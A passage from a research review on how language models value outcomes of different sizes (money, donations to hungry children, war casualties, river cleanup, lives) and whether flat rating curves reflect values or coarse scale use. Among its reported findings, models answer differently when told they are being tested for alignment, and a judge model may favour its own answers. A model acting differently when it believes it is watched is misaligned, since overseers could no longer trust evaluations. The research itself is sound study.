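In separate prompts, all nine chat models had flat curves in the shape game, with exponents from 0.01 to 0.37. Ten times the money raises the rating by 2% with the lowest exponent and multiplies it by 2.3 with the highest. GPT-4o mini had the flattest curve. Its fitted rating for winning £1 was 47.9 out of 50, which left almost no room to rate larger wins higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve was nearly as flat for wins, but its ratings were in the middle of the positive range, at 25.0 for £1 and 26.8 for £10. The scale's upper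 limit can't explain why that curve is flat, although coarse use of the scale might.

The models also differed from people in how they rated wins and losses. In separate prompts, eight of the nine chat models generally rated wins more strongly than equal losses, and this difference mostly shrank or disappeared when comparisons were visible.

### Two ways to draw a straight line

GPT-5 nano's list ratings were proportional to the sums of money mostly because the model repeated those sums. In 25 of its 30 lists, it gave the sum as the rating, rounded to a whole number, such as 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. In the other five lists, the ratings also followed a straight line, but a steeper one. In the share experiment, the model repeated the percentage in the same way in 13 of 30 lists.

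In these 25 lists, GPT-5 nano rated a win of £10 nine points higher than a win of £1, compared with a fitted gap of about 12 points in separate prompts. The exponent rose even though this gap was smaller, because the ratings of small wins fell almost to zero, which increased the ratio between the ratings of large and small wins. In separate prompts, winning any amount was worth more than 20 points, and the size of the win added a little more.

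Kimi K2.5's gap between £1 and £10 grew from about 11 points to 37, and its fitted curve on the list reached 50, the top of the scale, at £12, the largest sum shown. Psychologists would expect this from people. Marks and Vollberg cite range-frequency theory, a 1965 account by Allen Parducci in which people rate each item by its place among the items they have seen. GPT-5 nano's copied ratings fit that theory less well, because they used only about a quarter of the scale.

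A model can copy each number on the list, or give the largest item the highest score, without any view about how good it is to win £12. The straight line from the list therefore shows that the ratings followed the quantities, but not that the model values money in proportion to its amount. The flat line from separate prompts is no safer as a measure of value, because ratings can also be flat when a number is hard to judge on its own, as people's ratings of an unfamiliar exam score were.

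### When earlier ratings are in view

The list put other outcomes in view, but it also changed the answer from one number to a column of 40. Writing a column might lead a model to spread its ratings out even if it made no comparisons. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge this and rely on the condition with earlier ratings in view, where the model still answered one question with one number. The exponents also rose in that condition, to between 0.34 and 0.56 in the shape game, so the list format can't explain the whole effect.

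The prompts in that condition also grew longer with every question. Marks and Vollberg see no obvious reason why length alone would straighten a curve, but they did not test this, as they could have done, for instance, by filling the prompt with unrelated questions. In the shape game, the history also contained the model's answers to a series of gambling choices, which mentioned other sums. The share experiment left such choices out of the history, and the ratings straightened there too.

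Simulated participants varied widely around the average exponents in this condition. Some gave ratings that followed a straight line, while others gave ratings close to a step, with every win rated about the same. When Marks and Vollberg looked for the best formula for each participant, a single formula fitted best for 28 of Kimi K2.5's 30 participants in separate prompts. With earlier ratings in view, the participants were divided among five formulas, and the most common fitted best for 15.

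The order of questions probably explains much of this. Each participant saw the sums in a different order, and a high first rating for a small win leaves little room to rate larger wins higher. The group's exponent of 0.56 may therefore describe few individual participants.

People in the original experiment also rated one outcome after another and could remember their earlier ratings, so their results are best compared with this condition. Charpentier and colleagues analysed 56 volunteers who played for real money and found an average exponent of 0.51 for the feelings people expected and 0.43 for those they reported after the outcome. Both fall inside the models' range of 0.34 to 0.56. The models' curves were much flatter with separate prompts, but this doesn't show that models are less sensitive to money than people are, because no volunteer in that study rated just one sum.

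Evidence from other tasks also suggests that the other items in a prompt affect a model's judgments, even when the items are unrelated. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave five small open models 2,000 items per task, first one per prompt and then in random batches of 25. The tasks were to spot harmful comments, grade students' short answers and infer star ratings from reviews. Reshuffling the items into different batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harm and grades. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions changed far fewer.

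Xie and Alanwar also edited the prompts partway through an answer to find out what caused the effect. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%. So a batch can affect a decision through both the other items and the verdicts already given. With star ratings, where the models agreed closely with the true answers, new batches changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions. This resembles the human finding that comparison matters less when people already know what a value means. But these decisions were about which side of a cutoff an item falls on, so they don't show whether batches make a valuation curve steeper.

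### The model without chat training

Companies train chat models to give answers people like, which might have taught them to respond to any win with enthusiasm. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, provides a partial check on this. Because a base model continues text, Marks and Vollberg gave it an unfinished sentence rating the feeling of winning a certain sum, and took the first number it produced as the rating.

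Its curve was also flat, with an exponent of about 0.07, so ten times the money raised the rating by about 17%. A flat curve therefore doesn't require chat training. The text the model learned from may be enough, since people who write about winning something tend to say they were happy but seldom relate their happiness to the size of the prize.

The check is weaker than the main experiment. Marks and Vollberg collected these ratings months earlier, with 60 simulated participants and an older wording that did not mention the 50% chance. They call the result preliminary, and the provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test. They also never showed the base model the list, so it is unknown whether its ratings would have become more linear or whether that ability comes from later training.

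### The choices did not follow the flat ratings

Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a gamble and a sure amount, using the same range of sums. Some choices were between a certain win and a 50% chance of a larger one, with nothing otherwise. Others involved losses, or gambles that could end in either a win or a loss.

If a model's flat ratings measured how much it values money, they should predict these choices. The exponent for GPT-5 nano's wins was 0.16. If the model valued money that way and multiplied value by probability, a certain 16p would be as good as a 50% chance of £12. The smallest certain win in the experiment was 20p and the largest gamble paid £12, so the model should have taken the certain win whenever the alternative was a possible win.

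When each question had its own prompt, GPT-5 nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time across all question types if the gamble's expected value (the average payout over many tries) was higher than the sure amount, and 0.2% of the time if it was lower. Four other models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, took at least 94% of the better gambles and at most 10% of the worse ones. The remaining chat models were less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 84% of the better gambles and 11% of the worse ones, while GPT-4o mini took more than half of the worse ones.

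The mismatch does not prove that a model has one set of values for feeling and another for choosing. A choice shows several outcomes together, as the list does, and a model can easily treat a question with stated odds and sums as arithmetic, without valuing the outcomes.

In a more direct test, Marks and Vollberg used each simulated participant's own rating curve to predict its choices. They converted every sum in a gamble into its rating on that curve, estimated how much weight participants gave to wins, losses and sure amounts, and compared the predictions with those of standard models based on money. The comparison is most informative when the model can see its earlier ratings, because it can't consult them in separate prompts.

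GPT-5 nano's ratings predicted choices much worse than money did in that condition. In the shape game, Kimi K2.5's ratings predicted choices better than a money-based model fitted to all 30 participants together. That advantage disappeared when Marks and Vollberg fitted the money-based model to each participant separately, so the ratings may have helped only because they captured differences between participants. In the share experiment, the ratings' advantage over the model fitted to all participants together was small enough to be due to chance.

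By contrast, Charpentier and colleagues found that human volunteers' feelings predicted their gambles better than money-based models did in 99 of 100 random splits of the data.

Showing Kimi K2.5 its earlier answers made its ratings closer to proportional, but its choices in the shape game followed expected value less closely. The model took 94% of the better gambles and 10% of the worse ones in separate prompts, compared with 74% and 26% when its earlier answers were included.

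### From money to lives

The direction of the change is the finding most likely to carry over to lives. Evaluability isn't specific to money, and people show the same shift with polar bears. Xie and Alanwar's results on harm and grading make it less likely that other items influence answers only in gambling questions. This is an argument by analogy, and an experiment could show that it's wrong.

The exponents should not carry over to lives. The largest sum in the experiment was 60 times the smallest, which fits on a 50-point scale. If £12 scores 50, a proportional score for 20p is 0.8. But suppose a list runs from 1 life to 10,000, and 10,000 lives score 50. A proportional score for 100 lives is then 0.5, and anything smaller rounds to zero. The list prompt asked for whole numbers, so a model could not have produced an exponent near 1 over the whole list. It could not have copied the quantities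 either, as GPT-5 nano did, because 1,000 is off the scale. A version of the design for lives would need a different way to answer.

The exponent also matters more over larger ranges. When the number of lives is a thousand times as large, an exponent of 0.16 makes the value three times as large, while an exponent of 0.98 makes it about 870 times as large.

The wording of the question matters too. The models rated how they would feel, and feelings may reasonably grow more slowly than the sums that cause them. Few people would be ten times as happy with £10 as with £1. A question about how good it is to save lives calls for a different standard, since many people think each life counts equally. If a model has learned to apply that principle, its separate ratings could rise more steeply with the number of lives than they did with money. They could also be flatter, if the model gives almost any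 rescue a score near the top, as GPT-4o mini did with a win of £1.

Answers to one kind of question may not predict answers to another. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) gave eight models the same 15 outcomes in five kinds of prompt, including forced choices and direct questions about exchange rates. The outcomes concerned the models themselves, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. In the five models that gave enough usable answers, the rankings of outcomes were not very consistent across kinds of prompt, with a reliability of 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hung estimated that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 kinds of prompt.

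Ren and colleagues, in a study described in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), found a somewhat closer link. Across 42 models, the models' reports about their own states correlated with their choices between pairs of past interactions at 0.47 on average, and more strongly in more capable models. Neither study involved numbers of lives or compared ratings made alone with ratings made in a list. But if reported feelings are only loosely related to other measures of preference, they are a weak basis for conclusions about moral value.

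The comparison between conditions covers only two models. Marks and Vollberg say it demonstrates that the effect exists, and make no claim about how common it is. They collected the main data in June 2026, and by August Hung was testing newer models from both developers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. A more capable model might recognise that its separate ratings should be consistent, and choose a rule for the scale before answering. Such a rule is easy to find for money when the largest possible sum is known, but a model that sees only one number of lives can't know how large the others will be.

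## Do models respond to the size of what is at stake when shown one option?

In the most direct test involving people in danger, models gave less money when more people needed help. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, asked 16 models how much of $5 they would donate to starving children, giving only one number of children in each prompt. The average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for three million. The study measured donations rather than ratings of how good a rescue would be, and no published study appears to have collected such ratings for different numbers of lives in separate prompts.

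### One starving child or three million

Raiyan told each model that it was taking part in an economics study, had just earned $5 for completing a survey, and could give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. The prompt then described 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 children facing severe hunger. The models gave 2,492 usable answers, or about 400 for each number of children.

If the gift is a power of the number of children, the two averages imply an exponent of about −0.02. Marks and Vollberg found higher exponents for money, from 0.01 to 0.37, in separate prompts. Raiyan calls the result psychophysical numbing, which would make gifts level off, but they fell, like the human donations that Slovic describes.

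Giving less as the number of children rises isn't clearly a mistake in this experiment, because the prompt gave the number of children in need, not the number the gift would save. Five dollars buys the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or three million are. Every prompt also began with an explanation that the money would go towards a food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, whichever children were described next. A donor who cares about results has no strong reason to give more when more children are in need, and might give less if a few dollars seem too little to matter.

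The single child was named ("Amara, aged 6"), while the larger groups were anonymous. The name could explain part of the drop in gifts between one child and ten, but it can't explain why gifts kept falling as the groups grew larger.

In a second, cleaner experiment, Raiyan asked models for money towards medical treatment for either one malnourished child or eight. When the prompt gave no identifying details, the average gift was $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight. When it gave a name, an age and a short life story for every child, the averages were $3.60 and $3.59. The anonymous gifts did not rise with the number of children, so the models showed little sensitivity to numbers even without the stories. This weakens Raiyan's argument that the stories overrode that sensitivity.

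Half the prompts in the starvation experiment included a comparison to make the number easier to picture, such as 100,000 children filling a large football stadium. The comparisons raised gifts somewhat for the two largest numbers, which fits the evaluability hypothesis, but did not stop the overall decline.

The models also differed widely. The number of children explained a third of the variation in gifts from Meta's Llama 3 70B, but none of the variation in gifts from IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. In another of Raiyan's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the full $5 every time, so they could not give more to a larger group. GPT-5.2 gave more to millions of hungry people than to one named child ($3.95 against $3.27), while Kimi K2.5 gave less ($3.18 against $4.36). In most of the experiments, Raiyan told the models to answer "as a person would",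 so the gifts may partly reflect the models' predictions of how people behave.

One of Raiyan's experiments compared separate and joint evaluation, but it set a named child against anonymous millions, so it can't isolate the effect of numbers. When each prompt contained one cause, models gave an average of $2.94 to the named child and $2.78 to the millions. When they divided $5 between the two in a single prompt, they gave $2.47 to the child and $1.28 to a general fund for the millions, and kept the rest. The gap thus grew from 16 cents to $1.19. Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation weakens the preference for the named child, but bases this on a different comparison of averages. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because only the divided budget forces the causes to compete. Still, the results show no sign of the shift towards the larger group that Erlandsson found in people.

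### Casualties without numbers

Models respond much more strongly to casualties when the prompt describes them in words. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models play a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each request contained one of 32 scenarios, which set five features to "low" or "high": the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model judged each scenario ten times in each of two versions of the prompt, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

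Raising the number of civilian victims from low to high reduced models' willingness to start the war by 0.81 standard deviations (a measure of how widely a model's answers vary). The probability of success had a larger effect, at 1.14, and the number of military victims had a smaller one, at 0.33.

The second version of the prompt added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". With it, the effect of civilian victims was 0.88 standard deviations, and the change from the first version was small enough to be due to chance. Average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 points to 7.3, and the answers bunched near the bottom of the scale, so civilian victims made less difference in points than before. But civilian victims became the most important feature for 12 of the 20 models, up from three, mainly because the models gave less weight to the probability of success.

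The words "low" and "high" indicate whether the number of victims is bad by the standards of war, which a forecast of 3,000 deaths alone would not. Chupilkin acknowledges that the design can't establish how models respond to the number of casualties. But the large effect suggests that if a model's response doesn't change with the number of victims, the reason need not be indifference to them.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They promised the models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the text won a competition. Each prompt mentioned only one outcome, and many of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved among people of a certain religion or nationality, or among animals of a certain species.

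Zhou and Ackerman first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted rankings to its choices. These rankings predicted 94% of further choices correctly. AI judges then compared texts the models had written when promised different outcomes. Without seeing the promises, the judges favoured the text written for the higher-ranked outcome only 51% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well had a much larger effect, with the judges favouring the resulting text in 77% of comparisons.

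A model can therefore clearly prefer one outcome to another without its work visibly differing when it is shown only one of them. The outcomes also differed in who would be saved, so this result doesn't show how models respond to numbers alone. The models wrote no better for a favoured outcome than for no reward, so the promises may have failed as incentives.

### Early tests with other goods

An informal test of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave early evidence that models respond less to the size of a problem when each size appears in a separate prompt. The model had to recommend what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that took a day of work per week from each affected employee. The questions differed in the share of the workforce affected. When each question had its own chat, the recommended spending stopped rising once the problem affected more than a quarter of the workforce.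 It kept rising when the questions followed one another in a single chat, but they ran from the smallest problem to the largest, so the model may simply have continued the sequence.

The scarf and coat experiment in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* used another GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, with a separate request for each of about 1,000 answers. The less-is-better effect had a size (Cohen's d) of 9.25, compared with 0.69 for people in Hsee's original experiment and 0.78 for people in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments.

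These figures exaggerate the contrast between the model and people. Cohen's d divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the individual answers, so a modest gap can produce a very large d when the answers hardly vary. A d of 9.25 is only possible on an ordinary rating scale with very little variation, and the same model gave identical or nearly identical answers in six of the 14 experiments in the paper.

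Newer models give mixed results on a related task, in which people rate how attractive a gamble is. People who see a version with a possible loss rate it higher than people who see a version without one, although the loss makes the gamble worse. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini the earlier survey answers of about 2,000 people and had it respond as each of them, and its responses showed the same effect. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used the same survey data with newer models, and none of the three DeepSeek models showed the effect. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of the 16 human effects in the set, so a general inability to imitate people does not explain its result. Both studies had models play particular people judging gambles for money, so they are weak evidence about how models value lives.

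### Paying for cleaner rivers

The most thorough test with one option at a time concerns water quality. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, adapted a published survey in which households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins voted on policies to clean up their water. They told six models to advise a four-person household and asked for a yes or no vote on one policy at one price, with no larger or smaller policy for comparison.

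Each policy combined one of three improvements with one of three areas. The survey graded water from Level 1 (its natural state) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). A policy could improve all the water in an area by one level, bring it all to Level 3 or better, or bring it all to Level 2 or better. The area was the household's own watershed (the land that drains into its local rivers), a watershed of the same size elsewhere, or the whole study region, which was about 25 times larger and included the home.

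Alexander and Kling tested ten taxes, from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years, and three household incomes. They asked each question ten times, collecting 16,200 votes. They defined the model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes, and checked it against predictions from economic theory.

| Test | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Fewer yes votes as the tax rises | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini voted yes at almost any price, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did so for the home watershed. |
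| Nested scope | A minimum of Level 2 is worth at least as much as a minimum of Level 3 | One violation, by Haiku 4.5, small enough to be chance |
| Spatial extent | The whole region is worth at least as much as the home watershed | Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scored comparison. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight. |
| Income | Willingness to pay does not fall as income rises | No failures in 69 scored comparisons |

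Some of these comparisons are easy to pass, because a model that votes yes even at $3,000 has a willingness to pay above the range tested, and many comparisons with a lower figure then pass automatically. Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, including those at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax, at a household income of $100,000, Haiku's median answers were between $575 and $1,650. Haiku accepted every first-round price but gave a moderate limit when asked for one, so neither format revealed a stable value.

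The newest models valued larger policies more, but area had only a small effect on their answers. The table shows annual willingness to pay at an income of $75,000, using a second measure that Alexander and Kling obtained by fitting a curve to the votes. The human figures are averages from the original survey.

| Improvement | Respondent | Home watershed | Region 25 times larger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
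| One level | Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 | +27% |
| One level | GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 | +27% |
| One level | People | $316 | $300 | −5% |
| At least Level 3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,220 | $1,058 | −13% |
| At least Level 3 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,184 | $1,747 | +48% |
| At least Level 3 | People | $217 | $207 | −5% |
| At least Level 2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,808 | $1,753 | −3% |
| At least Level 2 | People | $492 | $463 | −6% |

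The two declines for Sonnet 5 could be due to chance and did not count as failures on the first measure. The estimates for the home watershed and the region come from rounds a week apart, and the developers may have updated the newest models in between. Alexander and Kling ran the tests at an income of $35,000 in a single round, and the verdicts were the same.

An increase of 27% for an area 25 times larger corresponds to an exponent of about 0.07. A proportional response would have required the household to pay nearly $29,000 a year from its $75,000 income, which no sensible adviser would recommend. Households also use nearby rivers more than distant ones. Sonnet 5 valued a one-level improvement in a distant watershed at $462, well under half its figure for the home watershed. Theory therefore requires only that the region be worth at least as much as the watershed it contains.

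But distance alone can't explain such a small increase. The region contains the home watershed plus an area equal to about 24 others. If each of those were worth $462, the value Sonnet 5 gave a distant watershed by itself, together they would add about $11,000. They added $308, less than the value of a single distant watershed judged alone. People similarly valued the distant watershed at $165 on average, but added nothing extra for the whole region.

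This could still be reasonable if a household cares less about other rivers once its own are clean. But a respondent who chose a price for "cleaner water" and largely ignored how much water was involved would give the same answers.

Both people and models responded more to the level of improvement than to the area improved. For the home watershed, Sonnet 5 would pay 48% more for at least Level 2 than for at least Level 3, and people would pay more than twice as much for Level 2 as for Level 3. Evaluability may be part of the reason. A scale with six labelled levels shows how good Level 2 is, while an area has no obvious best or worst value.

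The newest models gave higher estimates than people did of how much they would pay. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's estimates averaged about four times the human figures and Terra's about six times. The models' estimates also rose at least in proportion to income, whereas people's usually rise much more slowly. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could answer consistently and pass their tests without weighing what the policy would achieve. It could follow a simple rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant water.

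The reasons for accepting valuations that rise little with area mostly do not apply to the number of lives saved. A household may have little use for a second clean river, but rescuing one village does not make the people in the next village less worth saving. If a model valued saving 2,500 people only 27% more than saving 100, neither distance nor a household budget would justify the small difference.

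## Is a flat curve a flat valuation or a coarse use of the scale?

A model that gives nearly the same rating to saving 100 people and saving 10,000 may value the two rescues nearly equally, or it may value the larger one a hundred times as much but be unable to show this well on a scale that stops at 100. Ratings made one at a time look the same in both cases. Experiments on people, and on models that grade texts, show that ratings often don't reflect differences the rater can detect. No published experiment appears to have checked whether this happens when models rate numbers of lives.

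### From value to rating

A formula can keep the value of an outcome apart from the number a rater writes down:

r = g(V(N))

V(N) is again the value the model places on saving N lives, and g is the way it turns that value into a rating, r. *Certainty in Categorical Judgment of Size* describes human ratings of size in much the same way. A physical feature produces a subjective magnitude, which the person converts into a rating. An experimenter chooses N and observes r, but does not observe V or g separately.

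In an invented example, a model rates saving 100 people at 60 and saving 1,000 at 87. The value it places on saving lives could be proportional to the number of lives raised to the power 0.16, with g converting value into points at a fixed rate. Or the value could be proportional to the number of lives itself, with g raising it to the power 0.16. Ratings for other numbers of lives wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because both would produce the same rating for every number. If g stays the same and always gives more points for more value, we can learn the order of the outcomes from the ratings, but not the shape of the valuation curve.

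A model that values lives in proportion to their number could still have good reason to compress its ratings when it sees one programme per prompt. Proportional ratings require a fixed number of points per life. At one point per life, a programme that saves 100 people already scores 100, the top of the scale. At a hundredth of a point per life, saving 100 people scores 1 and saving 10,000 scores 100, but saving a million would score 10,000, far above the maximum. The right rate depends on the largest programme in the experiment, and a single prompt doesn't include that information.

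A model can get around this by rating each programme by the percentage of imaginable rescues that are smaller. If 90% of imaginable rescues save fewer than 100 people, 92% save fewer than 1,000 and 95% save fewer than 10,000, its ratings for programmes of those sizes will be 90, 92 and 95, which leaves five points for anything larger. An experimenter who treated these ratings as values would calculate an exponent of about 0.01, even though the model values every life equally.

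### How a list supplies the range

In joint evaluation, the model can see the smallest and largest programmes before it rates any of them. Parducci's range-frequency theory predicts what people do with this information. As *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* explains, the theory treats a judgment as a weighted average of where an item falls in the range and how it ranks among the other items. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* gives the formula:

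J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position between the smallest item (0) and the largest (1). F is its rank, also scaled from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on the range. The table shows the formula's results for a list of rescues, with range and rank weighted equally and each result multiplied by 100.

| Lives saved | R | F | Rating | Rating if the list also includes 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
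| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 30 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 38 |
| 100,000 | | | | 100 |

Adding one larger rescue cuts the rating for 10,000 lives from 100 to 38, although nobody values those lives any less. The spacing of the numbers also affects the shape of the curve. A rater who went only by rank would give the three original rescues 0, 50 and 100. Each tenfold increase would then add 50 points, which looks like a logarithmic valuation curve but comes entirely from the experimenter's choice of numbers.

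*Being paid relatively well most of the time* cites support for the theory from people's judgments of sweet drinks, tips, wages and personalities. The theory can also be compared with Kimi K2.5's ratings of the list of wins and losses that Marks and Vollberg used, where the ratings rose in a nearly straight line with the sums. For wins of £1 and £10, range alone predicts ratings of 4.2 and 41.7, and rank alone predicts 14 and 47. The model's fitted ratings were 4.6 and 42.0. It could have produced them just by placing each sum on the scale in proportion to its position between the ends of the list.

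People can set a scale before they have seen the whole list. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) asked 27 people to sort whole numbers into five ordered bins, one number at a time. Participants did not know the range in advance, and it changed with each set of 30 numbers. The average of the numbers in each bin was generally similar after five numbers and after 30. The screen showed each bin's current average, which made the task easier. Still, the result suggests why a few earlier ratings in the prompt might be enough to change how a model uses a scale.

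### When the rater already knows the answer

Ratings of plain numbers are a useful test of g, because every adult knows how the numbers compare. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, each person rated how large only one number was, and 9 got a higher average rating than 221. Birnbaum argued that 9 brings other single-digit numbers to mind, while 221 brings larger ones.

Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced the result to a simpler cause, which is that many people copied the number they were shown. On Birnbaum's scale from 1 to 10, people again rated 9 above 221, at 6.1 against 4.5, but more than half of those who saw the number 9 had answered "9", much as GPT-5 nano copied sums of money from the list. On a slider without numbers, people rated 221 above 9, with average positions equivalent to 3.8 and 2.6. The rating for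 221 was only 45% higher, though the number is almost 25 times as large. A shallow curve therefore doesn't mean that raters are unaware of the difference between the numbers.

Leong and colleagues also found cases that do fit Birnbaum's explanation. On the slider, people who saw −2 rated it higher than other people rated 2, probably because a negative number brings other negative numbers to mind. The number 9 also got higher ratings than 009. In these cases g depends on the item, so separate ratings may not even put outcomes in the right order. The same could happen with lives if "3 lives" suggests a car crash and "3,000 lives" suggests an earthquake or a war, where 3,000 may seem small.

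Moral ratings can have the same problem. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) reports nine experiments in which people's ratings could make a humiliating prank seem at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder. The result disappeared when people judged each act against an explicit benchmark, a method called magnitude estimation. The method also reversed the conclusion of an earlier study of moral luck, the question of how much to blame people for outcomes they couldn't control. This is the closest human evidence to ratings of lives, but the benchmark also gives people a second act to compare with the first, and that comparison may explain the improvement as much as the better scale does.

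### Differences that separate scores hide

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers. Researchers can check these grades against some independent measure of which answer is better, but they have no such measure for the value of lives.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. It scored each answer independently from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 distinct scores. Two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, compared with 16% for the reference scores that came with the data.

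Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both answers in each of 7,000 pairs and asked which was better. GPT-5 could call a tie but did so in only 4% of pairs, whereas its separate scores for the same answers tied in 60%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference favoured one answer. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right in 78.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference gap was small and 94.1% when it was large. GPT-5's verdicts would not have followed the reference in this way if comparison had merely forced it to invent a winner.

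Landesberg concludes that much of the problem came from coarse scores rather than an inability to tell the answers apart. GPT-5 may have judged one answer slightly better but given both a familiar score such as 85. But it may also have noticed a flaw in one answer only after seeing the other. In that case, the comparison improved its judgment, and it had not favored either answer when scoring them separately.

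Scoring answers separately sometimes works better than comparing them. In another test, Landesberg had models pick the best of four answers, either by comparing every pair or by scoring each answer separately. GPT-4.1 mini achieved 26% of the possible improvement over random choice by scoring and 12% by comparing. In a pilot with 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 80% by scoring and 69% by comparing.

### Winners that scores do not support

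Direct comparison can also produce a winner when there is little evidence of a difference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini 29 pairs of good answers. Each model compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. The average gap between paired answers' scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini.

The models could call a tie, but they often picked a winner anyway. On average, 13.6% of verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict, and for 28% of pairs the figure was above 20%. In 21 of the 29 pairs, GPT-4o mini usually favoured the answer labelled A. Yagubyan attributes this mainly to a preference for whichever answer comes first, but GPT-4o mini had also written the answers labelled A, so it may have been favouring its own answers.

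Yagubyan concludes that comparison can turn a weak or nonexistent preference into an unstable verdict. This is plausible for the pairs where the verdict kept changing, but in 14 of the 29 pairs it was stable, with only 2.9% of verdicts differing from the majority. The average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room on the scale to show any difference. Yagubyan had no independent measure of quality, so the stable winners could have been better answers or could have been favored by a stable bias.

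Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, avoided this uncertainty by creating the differences themselves. They tested six models that grade recordings of speech, and made some recordings louder without changing anything else. SQ-LLM gave the loudest versions the same scores as the originals when it graded each recording separately. In pairs, its preference rate for the louder version was 0.591, where 0.5 means no preference. UniSRM gave identical scores in 86% of cases when Huo and colleagues added a second of silence to each end of a recording. In pairs, its preference rate for the version with silence was 0.069.

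The models had therefore detected differences that their separate scores did not show. But in comparing recordings they also gave weight to loudness, which should not have counted because making a recording louder doesn't improve the speech in it. People made the same mistake, but they were nearly indifferent between a short sentence and a wordier one with the same meaning, preferring the wordier one at a rate of 0.547. The five models that could compare recordings preferred it at an average rate of 0.707.

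Unlike loudness, the number of lives saved is relevant. But a prompt that shows "100 lives" next to "1,000 lives", with nothing else different, makes it obvious that the question is about the number. The model may then give the number more weight than it would in a decision with many other considerations. People do the same when they compare two sales figures for a book and overestimate how much happier the larger one would make them.

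### Averaging over the possible scores

A model's probabilities can show a preference that its stated score does not show. Suppose a model is 60% likely to give each of two answers an 8. For one answer, the remaining 40% of the probability is on 9, and for the other it is on 7. The most likely score is 8 in both cases, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this with four models on two sets of answer pairs that people had judged. The average matched human preferences better than the most likely response in 92 of 120 comparisons. In one set, when GPT-4o scored answers separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. A 99-point scale did not eliminate the ties, which rose slightly to 20% for GPT-4o and fell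 from 35% to 24% for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Asking a model to reason before it scores can remove some of this information. When GPT-4o scored answers separately, writing an explanation first reduced the standard deviation of its probability distribution over scores from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Wang and colleagues think the model commits to one line of reasoning and then to the score that follows from it. The probabilities may therefore be less useful for models that always reason before answering.

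If a developer does not provide the probabilities, an experimenter can ask for several scores and average them. Landesberg tried this with five scores per answer on a sample of 500 prompts. The share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, but GPT-5's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Random variation breaks ties whether or not it contains information about quality, so fewer ties alone do not show that a measure has improved.

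Averaging ratings can recover a difference lost through rounding, but it can't recover the size of that difference if the model squeezes its values into a short part of the scale. If a model's average ratings for saving 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people are 90.2, 92.1 and 94.8, they are good evidence of how the model ranks the three rescues. The model could still value the largest rescue 5% more than the smallest or a hundred times as much.

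### What the money ratings suggest

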